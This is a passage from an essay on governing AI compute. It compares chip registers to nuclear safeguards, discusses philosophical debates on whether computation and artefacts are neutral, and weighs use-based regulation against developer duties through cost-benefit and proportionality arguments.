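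Like the minimum compute for a use, these figures are meant to show what is possible. The 20 tonnes of uranium for a power station, enriched to 4%, contain 800 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Few people would conclude from this that every country with a power station is building bombs.

Low-enriched uranium also needs watching because it is much closer to weapons grade than the percentages suggest. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and can remove only the other atoms. To reach 4% uranium-235, it would have to remove 825 atoms, leaving 175. It would have to remove another 140 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, but by the standard measure of enrichment effort, roughly two-thirds of the work for weapons-grade uranium is complete at 4% and about nine-tenths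 at 20%.

A government could therefore buy or make reactor fuel openly and later enrich it further in secret. The fuel's grade would accurately indicate civilian use when inspectors measured it, but would stop doing so within weeks or months. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year, because low-enriched uranium takes longer to turn into a weapon.

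To find out whether any uranium is missing, inspectors keep accounts:

Missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. It should have 600 left. If inspectors measure 590, ten kilograms are unaccounted for. That may be a measurement error, since a 1% error in measuring the deliveries would be 20 kilograms. If they measure 500, the missing 100 kilograms exceed a significant quantity, and the plant's operator has to explain where they went. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and dust samples to check that nobody has moved or enriched uranium between their visits.

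The IAEA can do this without identifying what a government wanted the missing uranium for. Its standard agreement with governments gives it the task of detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors have grounds to act once uranium has left the declared civilian programme. Scher and Thiergart's proposed register of chip activity would treat unexplained chip-hours much as the IAEA treats missing uranium. But unexplained chip-hours could have gone into almost anything, whereas the dangerous use of uranium is known in advance.

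### When is a measurement good evidence of use?

A reading that a suspicious use reliably produces is good evidence of that use only if few innocent uses would produce the same reading. Cannabis growers used a lot of electricity and some weapons designers needed fast computers, but many families also used a lot of electricity and weather forecasters also needed fast computers.

A threshold can also become less useful as innocent or suspicious uses change. As computers got cheaper, civilian buyers wanted speeds that had once been unusual, so the government raised its MTOPS threshold to avoid licensing ordinary business machines. In Sacramento, growers learned to use less electricity, so the police lowered their threshold and caught more innocent families. The enrichment needed for a simple bomb, by contrast, depends on physics, and cheaper centrifuges or better engineering won't make a power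 station need uranium enriched to 90%.

Both of these changes affect training compute, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. The United States has tried to remove the innocent uses of highly enriched uranium, which makes any remaining use more suspicious. A government couldn't easily do the same with large training runs. A research reactor can usually do its work with a lower grade of fuel, but many of the innocent uses of a leading AI model are the reason companies train it.

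## Is computing power a neutral resource?

Highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses, whereas computing power has so many that it is tempting to call it a neutral resource. "Neutral" can mean three things here:

- Compute is content-neutral if it has no subject matter.
- It is use-neutral if it serves any use equally well.
- It is value-neutral if it favours no values and no group of people.

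A postal service that never opens letters is content-neutral, but it is not use-neutral if it refuses to carry bulky items, or value-neutral if it charges islanders double.

An amount of computation is content-neutral. Computers are only partly use-neutral, because most are much better at some kinds of work than others. The way companies and countries currently share compute is not value-neutral.

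### A circuit that computes AND or OR

Computer chips consist largely of logic gates, small circuits that turn one or more input voltages into an output voltage. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs. A voltage between 0.2 and 0.7 volts is low, and one between 1.0 and 1.5 volts is high. The output is high only if both inputs are high.

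To treat this as logic, an engineer has to decide which voltage means 1 and which means 0:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

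Suppose a bank uses the gate in the lock of its vault. High voltage means "key turned" at the inputs and "unlock" at the output, so the vault opens only if two managers both turn their keys. A homeowner uses an identical gate in a burglar alarm, where low voltage means "window open" at the inputs and "sound the alarm" at the output, so the alarm sounds if either window is open. Someone who tested the gates with a voltmeter could predict every output of both, but couldn't tell from the voltages which gate was in the vault.

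Fresco and his co-authors conclude that nothing about the gate itself makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate. They call this the indeterminacy of computation. There are exceptions, such as the NOT gate. It turns low voltage into high and high into low, so it computes NOT whichever voltage means 1. Logicians call a function self-dual if, like NOT, it stays the same when every 0 and 1 in its inputs and outputs is swapped.

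Self-dual functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations of 0s and 1s, and a function can give either output for each, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. In a self-dual function, the output for one combination fixes the output for its opposite. For example, if 0, 1, 1 gives 0, then 1, 0, 0 has to give 1. That halves the number of free choices, so only 2^(2^(n−1)) functions are self-dual. This is 4 out of 16 functions with two inputs, and one in 65,536 with five. But engineers don't choose functions at random, so the share among real circuits may be quite different.

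Arithmetic on continuous quantities can be indeterminate too. Suppose a circuit receives 1 volt and 2 volts and produces 3 volts. It has added if the voltages stand for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but multiplied if they stand for powers of ten (10, 100 and 1,000).

### Does a computation need a meaning?

Philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of a circuit's states helps determine what the circuit computes. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that it does. On his "semantic view", one physical system often fits several mathematical descriptions, and the content of its states determines which is the relevant computation. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) calls the argument from such cases the "master argument" for the view.

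Oron Shagrir uses a circuit with three voltage ranges. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If middle and high voltages both mean "yes", the circuit computes OR, because it gives a yes when at least one input is a yes. If only high voltage means "yes", it computes AND. In a version that the philosopher Frances Egan discusses in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the circuit moves an arm in response to two sensors. Egan thinks of content as a "gloss", an interpretation added to the computation. Shagrir replies that, if so, the description of the computation is partly a gloss too.

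Piccinini (2015) argues in *Does Computation Require Representation?* that computers can compute without representing anything. For example, a computer can alphabetize meaningless strings of letters. Piccinini (2007) gives a more detailed account in *Computing Mechanisms*, defining a computing mechanism as one whose function is to turn input strings into output strings according to a general rule. The strings consist of "digits", which are states that the mechanism treats as different from one another.

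Piccinini thinks that the mechanism's parts, their functions and their organisation determine which voltages count as the same digit. In the three-range circuit, if the component that receives the output responds in the same way to middle and high voltages but differently to low voltage, then middle and high voltages are the same digit. An engineer can establish this by examining the component, without knowing whether the digit means "move the arm" or "approve the loan". Piccinini's article *Computation without Representation* (2008) defends this approach by looking at how computations are distinguished in the mathematical theory of computation.

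Piccinini's account also explains how a device can compute incorrectly. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, most people would say it has added wrongly. But if the calculator's physical behaviour alone determined what it was computing, one could say it had correctly computed some other function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* counts this as a possible advantage of Piccinini's view. It also notes that computer science doesn't seem to require that computations represent anything.

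Shagrir's strongest evidence is that familiar computing systems, such as laptops and brains, carry information about something, while stomachs and hurricanes don't. Piccinini can also exclude stomachs, because digestion doesn't process strings, but critics dispute whether his account succeeds. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects to its reliance on medium independence, roughly the idea that the same computation can run in different physical materials. Fresco et al., in *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*, develop the mechanistic approach further and hold that a system actually computes only in a context where it has a function.

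Even if Shagrir is right, an inspector trying to find out what a chip is being used for might know exactly which computation it is performing and still not know what that computation is about. On Shagrir's view, content affects the computation only by determining which physical states are grouped together. If "yes" and "no" came to mean "approve" and "refuse" instead of "move" and "stay still", the grouping would stay the same, and so would the computation.

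### What hardware can reveal about content

Some philosophers have gone much further than Fresco and his co-authors and claimed that any sufficiently complex object performs every computation. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to behave like a NOT gate that receives its own output as its next input. If such labelling were enough for computation, studying hardware would reveal nothing about what it computes.

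There are good reasons to reject that conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) require each physical state to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as the label attached to it. The rock fails this test because its temperature shows its position in the sequence, which a label of 0 or 1 does not. Fresco and colleagues add that a description of a system's physical behaviour is a scientific hypothesis that evidence can refute. Their gate may be an AND gate or an OR gate, but relabelling the voltages cannot turn it into a chess program.

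An observer can often narrow the possibilities further by looking at what a circuit is connected to. A nerve cell in locusts helps them escape from approaching objects by combining a signal for an object's apparent size with one for its speed. The two signals seem to add where they meet. But Gabbiani and colleagues found evidence that earlier parts of the cell compress the signals roughly as logarithms do, and that a later part reverses the compression. Adding two numbers' logarithms and then reversing the logarithm gives their product, so they concluded that the cell as a whole multiplies.

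Fresco and colleagues think that the point where the signals meet still computes both functions on its own, and that the parts around it merely use one of them. Another part of the animal could be using the other function at the same time. They take Piccinini to believe that the surroundings settle which function it computes. Either way, researchers learnt which function mattered to the locust by looking beyond the meeting point.

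An inspector with a copy of the data on a fraudster's computer could decode and read his e-mails, because the rules for encoding letters as 0s and 1s are public, as are the number formats that chips use. The indeterminacy of computation therefore gives the fraudster no practical protection, but the inspector relies on conventions that nobody could discover from the voltages alone.

Philosophers of computation ask what a complete record of a circuit's inputs and outputs leaves undetermined. A FLOP total is content-neutral for the simpler reason that it omits this record, so someone with only the total can't even recover the numbers the chip multiplied.

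### Can a computer serve any use?

*What Is Computer Ethics?* (Moor, 1985) calls computers "logically malleable", meaning that people can adapt them to any activity that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical operations connecting the two. A programmer can change which operations a computer performs and let its states represent anything. A spreadsheet cell may hold a price, a temperature or the number of pupils in a class. Moor therefore saw no reason to regard arithmetic as more natural to computers than any other use.

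The mathematics of computation supports much of the case for treating computing power as neutral. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine of its kind by following a coded description of it. This is why one computer can run a game, a payroll and a weather model, although each might once have required a separate machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, within the limits of their memory and the time available.

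No computer can compute every function. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so a single numbered list can contain all possible programs. There are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers for any such list, so most functions have no program. This rarely matters to a school or a bank, whose problems usually have programs. They are more likely to find that a program takes too long to run.

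Moor's thesis concerns what a computer can do, whereas use neutrality also requires it to do everything equally well. AI chips do some kinds of computation much better than others. Nvidia designed its A100 to multiply large tables of numbers. The chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but only 19.5 trillion on 64-bit numbers. Language models usually work well with 16 bits, but a physics simulation that needs 64-bit precision gets only a sixteenth of the advertised speed. The A100 also lacks the circuits for tracing rays of light that Nvidia puts in its gaming cards, so it is a poor choice for rendering some films.

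The A100 is still logically malleable, because the physicist can program it to run the simulation, only more slowly. A specialised Bitcoin-mining chip has a particular calculation built into its circuits, so nobody can reprogram it to teach algebra. Such a chip is therefore much better evidence of use, since somebody who runs 1,000 of them is almost certainly mining.

AI chips are specialised enough that a large order of them is probably for AI. Unlike mining chips, which serve a single use, they specialise in a kind of arithmetic that can be used to build a general-purpose model. A customer can then change what the model does by typing a different request. A school, a bank and a fraudster can all use Llama 3.1 405B on chips that would be poor at forecasting storms. AI chips therefore strongly favour some kinds of computing over others, but they are very nearly neutral among the many uses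 of a single language model.

### How a plan gives an object its function

Engineers can often work out a component's function from its structure. An engineer looking at an unfamiliar computer, for example, could tell from the fan's position and shape that it cools the chips. The purpose of the whole computer is harder to work out because it depends on what its users want to do.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, explain why with the idea of a use plan, a series of actions that somebody takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects. The plan for making coffee includes filling the pot with water and the filter with ground coffee. On their theory, one can justifiably call something an object's function only relative to such a plan. A person who does so must

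- believe that the object can do the thing in question, and that the plan works partly because it can
- be able to justify these beliefs
- have passed the plan on to other people, or have learnt it from someone who vouched for it.

An object's function depends partly on the object and partly on people's plans for it. A cooling fan can't translate, so nobody can justifiably plan to translate a novel with one. But when an object could serve several plans, examining it doesn't show which one somebody is following.

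People take aspirin, for example, in an occasional high dose to relieve pain and in a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. A chemist couldn't tell from analysing a tablet which use it was meant for, but a nurse who saw a patient take a small dose every morning could make a good guess, because the two uses call for different amounts at different times.

Similarly, the amount and timing of computation can separate uses whose plans call for different amounts or different timing. But the bank's plan and the fraudster's are the same until a customer replies, and neither uses the model after that.

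Houkes and Vermaas also distinguish use from proper use. Proper use follows a plan that society has accepted, usually because recognised designers made it known. People open tins of paint with screwdrivers, but few would say this is what a screwdriver is for. Oddly, on their theory, if the fraudster keeps his plan to himself, he doesn't meet the last condition, so he is using the model for fraud without giving it that function. If he teaches the plan to an accomplice, forging letters may become one of the model's functions relative to that plan, though still not a proper use.

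The idea of proper use works best for objects with few accepted plans for using them. A screwdriver's shape and packaging make its proper use fairly obvious. Houkes and Vermaas acknowledge that the proper use of a mobile phone is harder to identify, because the phone belongs to many plans, or clearly to none. A general-purpose language model seems to be a more extreme case, since its developer invites customers to devise their own plans for it.

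### Pitt's case that artefacts have no values

Even a computer that served every use equally well might favour some people over others. In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), the philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the value-neutrality thesis, that technological artefacts neither have nor contain values. On this view, an artefact could not favour anyone by having values of its own.

Pitt thinks of a value as something that a person or group endorses and that motivates them to act. A bridge can't endorse anything, so Pitt asks anyone who claims that it contains a value to say where the value is. The plans show lengths, angles and materials, but nobody can point to justice or contempt for the poor in them.

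Pitt argues that it tells us nothing significant to say a bridge embodies the values of the people who made it, because it would then embody so many values. Its many makers include politicians who want votes, engineers who want safety and contractors who want a profit.

Pitt doesn't deny that technology can do harm or that its designers can act badly, which makes his thesis stronger than it may first appear. He places the responsibility with people, who can be ashamed of a decision or change it. If a bank's computer unfairly refuses loans, he would have us ask who chose the data and who approved the system, because blaming the computer would excuse those people too easily.

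A chip seems neutral. An H100 performs the same multiplications for a bank as for a fraudster.

### Winner's bridges and tomato harvesters

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that artefacts can be political in two ways. A particular design can settle a dispute within a community, whether or not anyone intended it to. Some technologies may also require a certain kind of political organisation, or at least fit it much better than other kinds.

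Winner's most famous example of a design that settles a dispute is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York. He wrote, relying on a biography of Robert Moses, the official who built them, that Moses had kept the bridges low so that buses couldn't pass underneath. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who often travelled by bus, would then have had trouble reaching the beaches. Bernward Joerges, a sociologist, later challenged the story, pointing out that the parkways were already closed to buses. The example is therefore weak evidence of what Moses intended.

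Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's secret motives. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked tomatoes more cheaply than people could, but it cost tens of thousands of dollars and made sense only on large farms. According to Winner, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. He thought the machine suited the interests of large growers from the start, though he didn't think anybody had plotted against small farmers.

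Winner's main example of a technology that requires a certain political organisation is the atomic bomb. A state that owns one needs a strict chain of command to control it, however democratic the state is otherwise. Solar panels are compatible with centralised control but don't require it, and some of their supporters thought they suited small, self-governing communities better.

Pitt can accept much of this. He can agree that the harvester helped large farms and still deny that it contained a value. Researchers chose what to develop, farmers chose to buy it, and the university chose how to spend its money.

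Pitt's essay appeared in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), a collection edited by Peter Kroes and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and other contributors disagreed with him. Ibo van de Poel and Kroes argue that an artefact can embody a value if people designed it to serve that value and its properties enable it to do so. On their account, a sea dike embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from floods and it can do so. Pitt asks where the value is, and on this view it lies in the relation between the dike's height and strength and its intended purpose, so it would not be marked on a plan.

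Their definition also avoids Pitt's objection that there are too many values to count. A contractor may build the dike for profit, but nothing in its design makes it a means of earning profits for later owners. In the same collection, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers take the more cautious position that artefacts matter morally because they change which actions are open to people and how attractive those actions are. The harvester made large-scale farming more attractive, whatever values one thinks it contained.

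### Who has the computing power?

Chip designers sometimes choose between groups of customers, as Nvidia did when it used a mining limiter to favour gamers over miners. People could disagree about which value the limiter embodied under van de Poel and Kroes's definition, but the card clearly served one group better than the other.

Most of the evidence on whether compute favours some groups concerns its distribution. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examined 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance, China about 15%, and the rest of the world about 10%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80%, while that of universities and governments fell sharply. These figures are uncertain because the list covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and owners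 often keep such facilities secret. But the American lead is so large that it would probably remain even if the figures were considerably wrong.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, examines where cloud companies offer AI chips. It distinguishes countries whose data centres have the advanced chips best suited to training, countries that have only older chips more suitable for inference, and countries that have none. People in a country without chips can rent them abroad, but their own government can't inspect or regulate the data centre as easily as the host government can.

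Training a leading model takes far more computing power than most universities or small countries can buy. Like the tomato harvester, compute on this scale most helps those who can already afford it. Pitt could reply that companies and governments, not the chips, produced this distribution. He would be right about who is responsible, but value neutrality, as defined here, depends on whether compute favours any group, and it can do so even if no chip contains a value.

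Winner would probably ask whether large-scale computing requires such concentration or is merely compatible with it. We can't tell from the current distribution, since cheaper chips or public computing centres could change it. Sastry and colleagues say governments could use compute policy to change who has access to compute, which makes sense only if the technology doesn't fix the distribution.

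## When is it justified to regulate a resource whose uses cannot be seen?

If a school, a bank and a fraudster all use the same computing power, a rule about computing power affects all three. Such a rule can still be justified if some uses could do grave harm that the law can't stop in time or remedy afterwards, and if the rule places little burden on everyone else. Many investors and some researchers would rather have the law punish harmful uses than regulate the development of models.

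### The case for regulating only uses

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, argues that a model is only a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others. He says it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing a model can't itself be harmful. Howard was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most powerful models.

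Howard adds that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose device, because someone can always misuse it, for example by sending a blackmail threat from a computer. He would make people liable for the harm they do with a model and set special rules for high-risk applications such as medicine. He would secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose the connection.

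He also worries about the concentration of power. A company can prevent misuse of a general-purpose model only by keeping it private and selling a restricted service. The few organisations with the full model would then have a large advantage over everyone else, and licences would make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of fraudulent e-mails to reach a similar conclusion. They point out that the e-mail itself is usually ordinary. The harmful part is the web page or attachment that it asks the reader to open, and the fraudster needn't show that to the model. A model could therefore avoid writing fraudulent e-mails only by refusing to write any e-mails. They want most defences against misuse to operate where the attack arrives, as e-mail scanners and lists of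 dangerous web addresses do.

They make exceptions for a few outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with many of their points but objects to any blanket rule about where safety measures belong.

For the bank's fraudster, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right, because his victims are better placed than the model to discover the fraud.

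### Investors and officials who agree

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has become a prominent advocate of regulating only the uses of AI. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a statement on the firm's website, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no special rules for making hammers. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls regulating development "a bank shot" because it addresses harm indirectly, whereas prosecuting fraud addresses it directly.

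Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would have to pay for compliance. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), an article from a group that campaigns against the firm, reports that the firm is also spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy. This interest is a reason to check the historical claim in Perault's argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Perault writes that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how companies make it. That is true of hammers, but carmakers have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, and drug companies need approval before they sell a drug.

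The firm's own proposals also go beyond punishing uses. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for their ability to help with chemical or biological attacks, or to evade human control. The roadmap also calls for Congress, not the states, to lead in regulating development.

President Trump's administration takes a similar approach. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that it has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, while Trump and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission promise to enforce existing laws strictly. In September the White House got leading AI companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes founders and investors who expected the hands-off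 approach to raise profits. It also quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, saying that the accord "is no substitute for hard law".

Trump's exact position is unclear. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as telling Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that he opposed any "robust" regulation of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) instead describes the regulation he opposed as "globalist", a narrower objection that would leave more room for American rules.

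His government does regulate the resource itself when it considers the danger serious enough. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require US licences for supplying advanced AI chips in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, according to Business Standard. The aim is to stop China and other adversaries from using American-designed chips from abroad, whatever they want to compute.

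### When punishment comes too late

Howard infers that developing a model can't be harmful from the claim that a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. That claim is also true of many things that governments control long before anyone uses them. A smallpox sample in a sealed freezer harms nobody, but international agreement allows only two laboratories in the world to keep the virus, because once someone releases it, a prosecution can't undo the result.

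The legal scholar Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when a society should regulate to prevent harm and when it should let victims sue. Lawsuits work well if the people who create a risk understand it better than the government does. They are also cheaper, because courts act only when something has gone wrong. But they deter poorly if the person responsible can't pay for the damage or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

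By these criteria, e-mail fraud mostly belongs to the police and the courts. Each loss is limited, banks can often refund it, and the victims know something has happened. A fraudster abroad may escape, but a duty on everyone who trains a large model would do little to change that. The police and the courts are less suited to an engineered epidemic, because a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, a terrorist may not care about prison, and no court can compensate the dead. Shavell's point about knowledge still counts in favour of liability, since developers usually know more about their models than officials do. But it also suggests a modest duty to test the models and tell officials the results before any harm occurs.

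The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify under Howard's original distinction between "usage" and "development", because it began during a test, and testing a model seems to be part of developing it. He later replaced those terms with "deployment" and "release" in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), and counted a company's internal use of its own model as deployment. By that definition, the break-in was a harmful use, and a rule about uses could cover it. But to prevent such a use, the rule would have to apply inside the laboratory during testing, and officials would have to know which laboratories to visit.

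### When a duty is worth its cost

Suppose a law requires developers to test their models and protect them against theft. The duty is worth imposing on a developer if

c < p × r × H

where

- c is what the duty costs that developer in a year
- p is the chance that, without the duty, the developer's model would lead to a serious harm that year
- r is the share of that risk the duty removes
- H is the size of the harm in money.

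A regulator can apply the formula without identifying any particular use, because the chance p already combines everything customers might do with the model. The regulator has to estimate the total risk but doesn't need to know which customer it comes from. Similarly, an insurer sets the price of car insurance without knowing which driver will crash.

All the figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation:

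| | Large developer, catastrophic attack | Small developer, catastrophic attack | Large developer, e-mail fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the duty (c) | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of harm (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Certain |
| Share prevented (r) | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Size of harm (H) | $100 billion | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Expected benefit (p × r × H) | $20 million | $200,000 | $500,000 |
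| Worth imposing? | Yes | No | No |

In this example, the duty is worthwhile only for the large developer, and only because of the catastrophic attack. The fraud is certain to happen, but the duty would prevent too little of it to justify the cost on that basis alone. A compute threshold can help separate the first two columns if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous, as its defenders argue.

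Opponents of upstream duties can put their objections in the same terms. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that a developer could split a training run among several data centres so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. If enough developers did this, r might fall from 20% to 4%. The expected benefit for the large developer would then be $4 million, less than the duty costs. The essay also warns that heavy-handed control could drive development out of sight, as prohibition did with the drug trade, which could make r negative.

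Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, another essay from 2024, argues that such evasion is very unlikely, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have to lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is convincing about companies that want to do business openly in the United States, but less so about a hostile government.

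Howard goes further and says that limits on training compute are impossible to enforce, because gamers around the world could pool their graphics cards. If a gaming computer performed 20 trillion operations per second, a million of them would need about 58 days at full speed to perform 10^26. In practice they would take much longer, because they would have to exchange corrections over home internet connections. A secret project with a million participants also seems unlikely, so his argument shows that some developers might evade the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would be useless.

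Existing laws about uses matter too, because the duty should get credit only for harm that they wouldn't have prevented anyway. If they already prevent a share u of the harm, the condition becomes

c < p × (1 − u) × r × H

If u is 80%, the large developer's figure falls from $20 million to $4 million, and the duty is no longer worthwhile. The disagreement is perhaps easiest to state as one about the size of u. Someone who thinks that police, courts and e-mail scanners can handle nearly everything believes that u is close to 100%. It may be fairly high for fraud, but a high figure would be hard to defend for an attack that spreads before anyone notices it.

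The cost c should also include what society loses if a developer abandons a model because of the regulation. If a $5 million duty led a company to drop a model that would have been worth $30 million to its customers, the cost would be at least $30 million. The concentration of power that Howard worries about also belongs in c, although nobody knows how to put a price on it.

The formula is also easy to abuse. With the large developer's figures, the duty is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 4,000. If H were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, a chance of 1 in 400,000 would be enough. No one can estimate such small chances reliably, so anyone can justify almost any duty by assuming a large enough disaster.

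In a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's speakers conclude that governments should regulate harmful uses until they better understand the additional risks of AI. But somebody has to test the most advanced models to find out what those risks are. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend such tests as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do. Transformer proposes restricting a model only if its test results are bad. Testing first is sensible when p is so uncertain, because a duty to test is less burdensome than a ban and produces evidence about p.

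### Why should innocent developers pay?

Even if the duty is worth its total cost, most of the companies that pay for it have done nothing wrong. Suppose there are 20 large developers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. In 98 years out of 100, none of them would, and all 20 would still pay $5 million. The formula adds up costs and benefits but doesn't account for whether it is fair to impose the costs on these companies.

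The usual reply is that precautions aren't punishments. Careful drivers have to obey speed limits and pay for insurance, and nobody takes this as an accusation. What matters is whether the burden is proportionate. European courts ask whether a measure

- has a legitimate aim
- helps to achieve it
- goes no further than necessary
- imposes a burden in proportion to the benefit.

A requirement to report large training runs could pass all four tests. A ban on large training runs would need much better evidence of danger, because it would also stop harmless ones. The same measurement can therefore justify a mild rule but not a severe one. The treatment of some Sacramento households showed that a high electricity bill can justify sending a letter but not conducting a search.

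Leaving development unregulated also burdens people who have misused nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences against misuse impose "a great cost on the rest of society". Banks have to buy better e-mail scanners, and ordinary people have to learn to distrust realistic videos. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers are morally obliged to bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from their models, but that the law has no tool to make them do so. A duty on large developers would be such a tool, though a crude one.

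### What the ethics of dual-use research adds

Biologists have faced a version of this problem for longer. In 2001, Australian scientists seeking to control mouse plagues reported adding a gene to mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and many that had been vaccinated. By publishing the result, the scientists warned the world about a danger, but they may also have shown a terrorist how to make smallpox more dangerous.

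Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, treat such cases as a dilemma for well-intentioned scientists. Research meant to improve health may also give others the means to kill, so a scientist's own purpose doesn't settle whether she should do or publish it. They consider options ranging from leaving that decision to the individual scientist, through control by universities or an independent authority, to giving it to the government.

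This supports the idea that society may restrict an activity because of what other people might do with its results. But Miller and Selgelid identify worrying research by its content, listing types of "experiments of concern" such as making a disease resistant to vaccines. An official who counted only the test tubes in each laboratory would miss the mousepox experiment and inspect many harmless ones. Dual-use ethics therefore supports a compute threshold only as a way to choose which models' capabilities to test.

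John Forge's *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2010) explains why the possibility of misuse is too weak a reason for control. Almost anything, including a kitchen knife or a chemistry textbook, can serve as a weapon or help someone make one. Forge would call something dual-use only if the risk or threat is great enough, considering whether anyone is able and willing to misuse it. By this standard, a student's graphics card wouldn't count, even though a weapons designer could use one. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips might count if there were evidence both that it could produce a model capable of helping with an attack and that somebody wanted such help.

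### Why it can be good that a rule ignores content

An advantage of compute thresholds is that officials can apply them without reading anyone's messages. A cloud company can report how many operations a newspaper performed without revealing which politician the newspaper was investigating.

A content-neutral threshold also treats lawful uses alike. If officials had to approve the purpose of every large training run, they might approve a model that writes speeches for the governing party and delay one that writes for the opposition. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the developers of both models have the same duties once training reaches that amount. This protects people from officials' preferences, but it doesn't make the burden equal, since a rich company can meet the same duties more easily than a poor one.

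American free-speech law also values content neutrality, though it uses the term in a different sense. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. He was convicted under a law against destroying draft cards, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). It held that a law may limit expression incidentally if

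1. the government has the constitutional power to make it
2. it furthers an important government interest
3. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression
4. it limits expression no more than is essential to further the interest.

Everyone at the courthouse could understand O'Brien's message, but the Court considered the law content-neutral because the government's reason for it, keeping the draft system running smoothly, didn't depend on that message. A FLOP total is content-neutral in a different sense, because it contains no message. A city's limit on the loudness of concerts is content-neutral in both senses, since the meter doesn't record the lyrics and the limit is meant to let the neighbours sleep.

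A neutral measurement doesn't guarantee a neutral law. A government could set a compute threshold just low enough to cover one company whose chatbot had criticised it. The threshold would still measure only compute, but the law would fail O'Brien's third condition if a court established the real reason for it. The Supreme Court was reluctant to look for hidden motives in O'Brien's case, even though Congress had passed the law at issue there while protesters were burning draft cards.

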